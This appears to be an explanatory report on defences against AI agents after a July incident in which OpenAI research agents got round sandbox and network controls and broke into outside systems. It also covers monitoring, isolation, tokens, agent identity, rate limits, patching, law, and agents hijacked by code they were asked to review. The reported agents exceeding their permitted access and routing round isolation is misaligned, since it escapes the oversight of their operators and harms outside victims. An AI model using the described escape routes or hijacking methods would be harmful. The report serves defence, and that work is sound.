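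In the worst case, agents would have about an hour before anyone intervened. That response would have been fast enough at Hugging Face, where the main advance took most of 13 hours, but the PaperCut attacker's agents entered 78 organisations in their first hour. OpenAI is working on systems that stop a test if nobody responds, and eventually wants severe cases to trigger a shutdown automatically. This monitoring also depends on agents continuing to write down their plans as openly as they did in July.

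Monitoring also takes a lot of computing power. Techzine (2026) reports that OpenAI has set aside 20% of its training and evaluation computing power for it.

Isolation limits what agents can reach if nobody notices them in time. OpenAI now runs high-risk agents in virtual machines behind two separate layers of network controls, so an agent that gets through one should be stopped by the other. It also bars these agents from indirect routes to the internet, such as the package service they used in July. The security company Rapid7 recommends treating every service between a capable agent and the internet as part of the security boundary.

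Such boundaries are hard to get exactly right. Techzine describes how OpenAI let some agents read the web without writing to it, by allowing only a type of request that normally just retrieves a page. But some older sites, including DseWiki, accept posts through such requests.

OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks to make these changes, and its largest planned training runs were still on hold on 18 August, according to Fortune (2026). Few companies will accept such a delay if their competitors keep going. Most of the evidence for the remedies comes from running the new monitors retrospectively on July's transcripts. The suspected attack on a cryptocurrency exchange in September suggests that the controls still had gaps.

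### Narrow, short-lived permissions

If an agent needs to read one mailbox for ten minutes, the mail service can issue it a temporary key, called a token, so the owner doesn't have to share a password. The token lets the agent read that mailbox but not send mail, and it expires after ten minutes, so a thief who finds it later can't use it.

The July attack shows how much this could help, because all 14 of the exposed Hugging Face credentials still worked and allowed changes to the accounts. At OpenAI, agents also obtained package-service tokens that were valid for a year.

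Permissions protect a service only if the service checks them on every route. OpenAI removed the agents' shared login from new research work on 5 and 6 July. Two days later an agent still built a new message board, because the package service accepted some requests without a login.

For most owners, the main drawback of limiting agents' access is inconvenience. Someone has to decide what each agent needs, and an agent whose token expires halfway through a job has to request another. Many older services offer only a single password that gives full access, so their owners can't narrow an agent's access without replacing or modifying the service.

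### Identities, rate limits and tracing

When a website receives a strange request, its operator usually sees only an internet address and a label that the sender can fake. A verifiable identity would replace the label with a digital signature. The agent's owner or developer signs each request with a secret key, and the website checks the signature against a matching public key. Nobody can forge the signature without the secret key, so the operator knows whom to contact or block.

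Companies are building systems to identify agents, but the web had no common one in 2026. The security newsletter Resilient Cyber reports that Microsoft defined identity standards for agents in Entra, its system for managing logins. Another project, AAuth, has working demonstrations, software libraries in three languages, and drafts at the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical standards. These drafts are proposals that websites don't have to adopt. The Center for Internet Security, a nonprofit, has published three guides that extend its security recommendations to agents and their connectors.

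Signatures would help most when an honest owner's agents misbehave. Hugging Face could have used them to identify whose agents were attacking it in July, but those agents were already using stolen credentials and other companies' services, so they would probably have avoided signing their requests. A hijacked agent would sign the attacker's requests with its owner's key, so the signature would identify another victim instead of the attacker.

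Websites could refuse unsigned requests from agents, but an agent can pretend to be a person using a browser. To prevent that, websites would have to make people prove who they are as well, and many people would reasonably object to the loss of privacy.

Rate limits, which cap how many requests a visitor can make in a given time, also depend on identity. At one request per second, a single visitor would need about 56 hours to make the 200,000 requests that agents sent to the US Department of Education. If the same agents could pass as 1,000 visitors, they would need just over three minutes. Limits at each website would also do little against a campaign like PaperCut, in which each victim may see only a few requests. A cloud provider or AI company can see more of the pattern and limit the whole account, but an attacker who runs an open-weight model on hijacked machines has no such account.

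Tracing is easier inside a company because one organisation controls the records. OpenAI's agents shared a login, which made it harder to tell which agent had done what. Giving each agent its own credentials would solve that problem with little effort.

### Making software harder to break

Automatic updates are the quickest improvement for most owners, because nobody has to notice a fix and install it. Security Affairs' *AI speeds flaw discovery, forcing rapid updates, UK NCSC warns* reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) recommends updating by default, with exceptions for safety-critical systems. The NCSC also recommends automatic "hot patching", which installs a fix while the program keeps running. A bad update would also reach everyone sooner, and rushed patches have recently caused outages, so makers need to release updates in stages and be able to withdraw them.

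Rewriting old C and C++ code in a memory-safe language such as Rust would remove a whole class of flaws instead of fixing them one at a time. One proposal, the Great Refactor, would rewrite 100 million lines in Rust by 2030. That is more than twice the size of the Linux kernel but a small part of the world's code. AI could do much of the translation, though people would have to make sure the new program behaves like the old one. The NCSC also wants makers to consider CHERI, a processor design that attaches limits to the memory addresses a program uses, so the chip blocks attempts to exceed them. It can protect existing C code with fewer changes than a rewrite, but only on new chips.

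Programmers can specify exactly what a program must do and have a computer check a mathematical proof that the code does it for every possible input. AI makes these machine-checked proofs much easier to write. But Madhavapeddy (2026), in *The Internet needs an antibotty immune system, stat*, doubts that proofs will ever cover every layer of hardware and software. For example, a proof that an encryption program never misuses memory may not cover how long each operation takes, and an attacker may be able to work out a secret from the timing. He expects AI attackers to start from the parts that nobody has proved and work their way in.

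The measures above don't fix a camera or pump controller that can't take updates. An owner who can't replace or disconnect such a device can put it behind a newer one that filters its traffic. This is usually cheaper than replacing a working pump, but the newer device needs prompt updates.

### An immune system for the internet

*Steps towards an Ecology for the Internet* (Madhavapeddy, Reynolds and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to protect devices that their owners neglect. Each computer on a network would scan its neighbours for malicious software and weaknesses. A computer that found a vulnerable device could break in through the flaw and install a fix. If no fix existed, nearby machines could filter the device's traffic or cut it off from the network.

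Defenders would be faster because a botnet has to search huge ranges of internet addresses for victims, while a defender's computer in a house might have 20 devices to check.

The proposal also calls for using AI to generate many versions of the same program, all following one specification but differing in details it leaves open. An exploit written for one version might then fail on another. This would work better against a worm with a fixed set of exploits than against one whose agents study each machine. A mistake in the specification would still affect every version, and software makers would have to test and support far more versions.

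The proposal is still a thought experiment, and the dangers are serious. Madhavapeddy and colleagues point out that a machine can't easily tell a light bulb from a pacemaker, and a failed repair to a pacemaker could kill someone. They suggest layers of controllers to restrict what each defender may do, but an attacker who captured a controller could use the whole system. Attackers could also learn how an exploit works from the warnings that machines pass to each other.

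The law is another obstacle. Madhavapeddy quotes Justin Cormack, who knew a maintainer whose software was running unpatched on millions of devices. The maintainer wanted to fix them remotely and was able to, but a lawyer advised that it would be illegal. A home router that warns the owner and isolates a device with the owner's consent would be less drastic and avoid much of this legal trouble, but it would help only owners who had installed one.

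### A head start for defenders

Companies can also give their strongest models to defenders first. Just Security's *Too Dangerous to Deploy* describes how Anthropic opened Project Glasswing to 11 founding partners and 40 other organisations, provided usage credits, and donated $4 million to open-source security groups. OpenAI set up a similar programme, Trusted Access for Cyber.

In Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, Bruce Schneier and David Lie objected that Anthropic, a private company, was deciding which critical systems to defend first, while people who had no say would be harmed by its mistakes. They thought Anthropic was trying to act responsibly, but wanted independent audits, mandatory publication of overall performance figures, and funded access for academic and civil-society researchers. They also doubted that 50 companies had enough expertise, because finding flaws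 in a heart device or a factory controller may take a specialist in that field, and an attacker could be one.

Wider access would increase the chance of a leak, and Just Security reports that at least one group had already gained access to Mythos Preview through one of Anthropic's suppliers. This risk is a good reason to be careful about sharing the model, but not a reason to withhold audits and performance figures.

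Model safeguards meant to stop attackers can also hinder defenders. When Hugging Face's staff tried to analyse the July attack, commercial models refused to process the exploits, so they ran the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on their own machines, according to MindStudio, which sells tools for building agents. Trusted access can prevent this if a company's security team enrols before it needs help.

Attackers can use the same fallback. Willison (2026) describes Madhavapeddy's demonstration of how quickly agents can find a flaw once someone has hinted at it. When Claude Fable refused, Madhavapeddy switched to DeepSeek V4 Pro. Schneier argues in *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability* (Schneier on Security) that guardrails won't work in the long term, because people will pass around open models without them.

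Glasswing's head start lasted from April until October, when an open-weight model reached a similar level on cybersecurity tests. By early November, most of the open-source flaws that Anthropic had reported were still unfixed. The head start still helped companies like Mozilla, which could use the time to repair their own products. Future programmes would help more if they paid for people to write and test fixes as well as for finding flaws.

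### What governments have done

Most government action so far is advice. On 1 May, NCSC technology chief Ollie Whitehouse told organisations to prepare for a "patch wave", a rush of urgent updates as AI uncovers old flaws (The Record, *British cyber agency warns of looming ‘patch wave’*). He advised them to patch internet-facing devices first and then work inwards (Infosecurity Magazine, *NCSC Warns of an AI-Fuelled “Vulnerability Patch Wave”*). This order makes sense for organisations that can't patch everything at once, because most intruders have to get past those devices first.

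In June, the heads of the cybersecurity agencies of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand issued a joint warning, *The AI shift in cyber risk* (2026). They asked leaders to disconnect systems that don't need to be online, patch faster, deal with unsupported systems, restrict access to critical systems, and rehearse for break-ins. They acknowledged that none of this was new. Schneier notes that security professionals have given much the same advice since at least 1998, which suggests that another reminder won't be enough for organisations without money or staff.

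In the United States, officials test models' hacking abilities with classified benchmarks under President Trump's executive order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Developers can give the government up to 30 days' access to the most capable models before trusted partners receive them. The order does not authorise compulsory licensing, according to the law firm Taft in *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. Within days, OpenAI agreed to take part, according to Dent (2026) in *OpenAI will let the US government review its AI models before release*.

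The arrangement may be less voluntary than it looks. Lawfare reported in October that the Commerce Department had used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models from 12 June until 1 July.

Developers may also choose the trusted partners together with the government, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) explains. This partly answers Schneier and Lie, because an elected government now has some say in who gets protected first. But the public can't check how it makes these choices. The White House finalised the rules in August but had not released them by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The Information reported in early November that the White House was still refusing to release them. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) adds that the government largely left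 out open-source developers when it previewed the rules. In October, the White House and some leading AI companies published a voluntary Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026) describes it as a step towards self-regulation that leaves other questions open.

Since 11 September 2026, the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act has required makers of connected products sold in the EU to report severe security incidents and flaws that attackers are exploiting. They must send an early warning within 24 hours and the main notification within 72 hours, according to itcko's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2026). ENISA's *CRA Single Reporting Platform Factsheet* (2026) states that organisations that look after open-source software must also report, to the extent that they are involved in developing such products.

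These reports should help authorities notice a campaign like PaperCut early. They won't reduce the backlog of flaws that nobody has exploited yet, and they don't oblige a school to install a fix. It is also unclear whether the duty to report exploited flaws covers an agent that breaks in while trying to finish an honest task. The law firm Freshfields explains that a flaw counts as actively exploited when there is reliable evidence that a "malicious actor" has used it without the system owner's permission. The separate duty to report severe incidents might cover this case, because it depends on the effect on the product's security.

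The rest of the Act's requirements apply from December 2027, when makers will have to meet security standards before they sell a product. NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) notes that makers will also remain responsible for handling a product's flaws throughout its operational life. That could mean fewer abandoned devices, but many makers aren't ready. Greenbone's *The September 2026 CRA Deadline* (2026) cites a survey in which 66% of software producers were unfamiliar with the Act, a larger share than the year before.

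### How much an agent may touch

Every measure that restricts an agent also makes it less useful. OpenAI describes its old sandbox rules, which let agents install software, as a balance between security and usefulness. Wibowo and Polyzos argue that each capability a developer adds to an agent gives attackers another way to attack it. Assistants such as OpenClaw are popular largely because they can reach their owners' files and online accounts. Krebs on Security (2026) describes how that access is changing what organisations have to defend.

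Even defensive work involves this trade-off. Researchers at the AI Now Institute showed that when people asked popular agents from Anthropic and OpenAI to check whether outside code was safe, the code could hijack the agents and run malicious commands on the user's machine. An agent has to read suspicious code to check it, so it should read it on a machine that holds nothing valuable.

The town library faces the same choice each time it gives its agent another permission:

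| Permission added | What the agent can now do | What a hijacker might do |
|---|---|---|
| Read public web pages | Compare paper prices | Mislead the librarian about a price |
| Read the mailbox | Summarise and sort email | Leak private messages through web requests |
| Send email and spend up to $200 a month | Answer suppliers and reorder paper | Send scams in the library's name and waste $200 |
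| Log in to payroll | Pay the staff | Redirect everyone's wages |

The first three permissions cover most of the library's routine work, while the fourth saves perhaps an hour a month and puts far more money at risk. The library could give the payroll login to a second agent that never reads email or web pages and accepts only a form listing each employee's hours. If the email agent filled in that form and was hijacked, it could still enter false hours, but it couldn't change the bank accounts. The librarian would have to check the short list of hours before payday.
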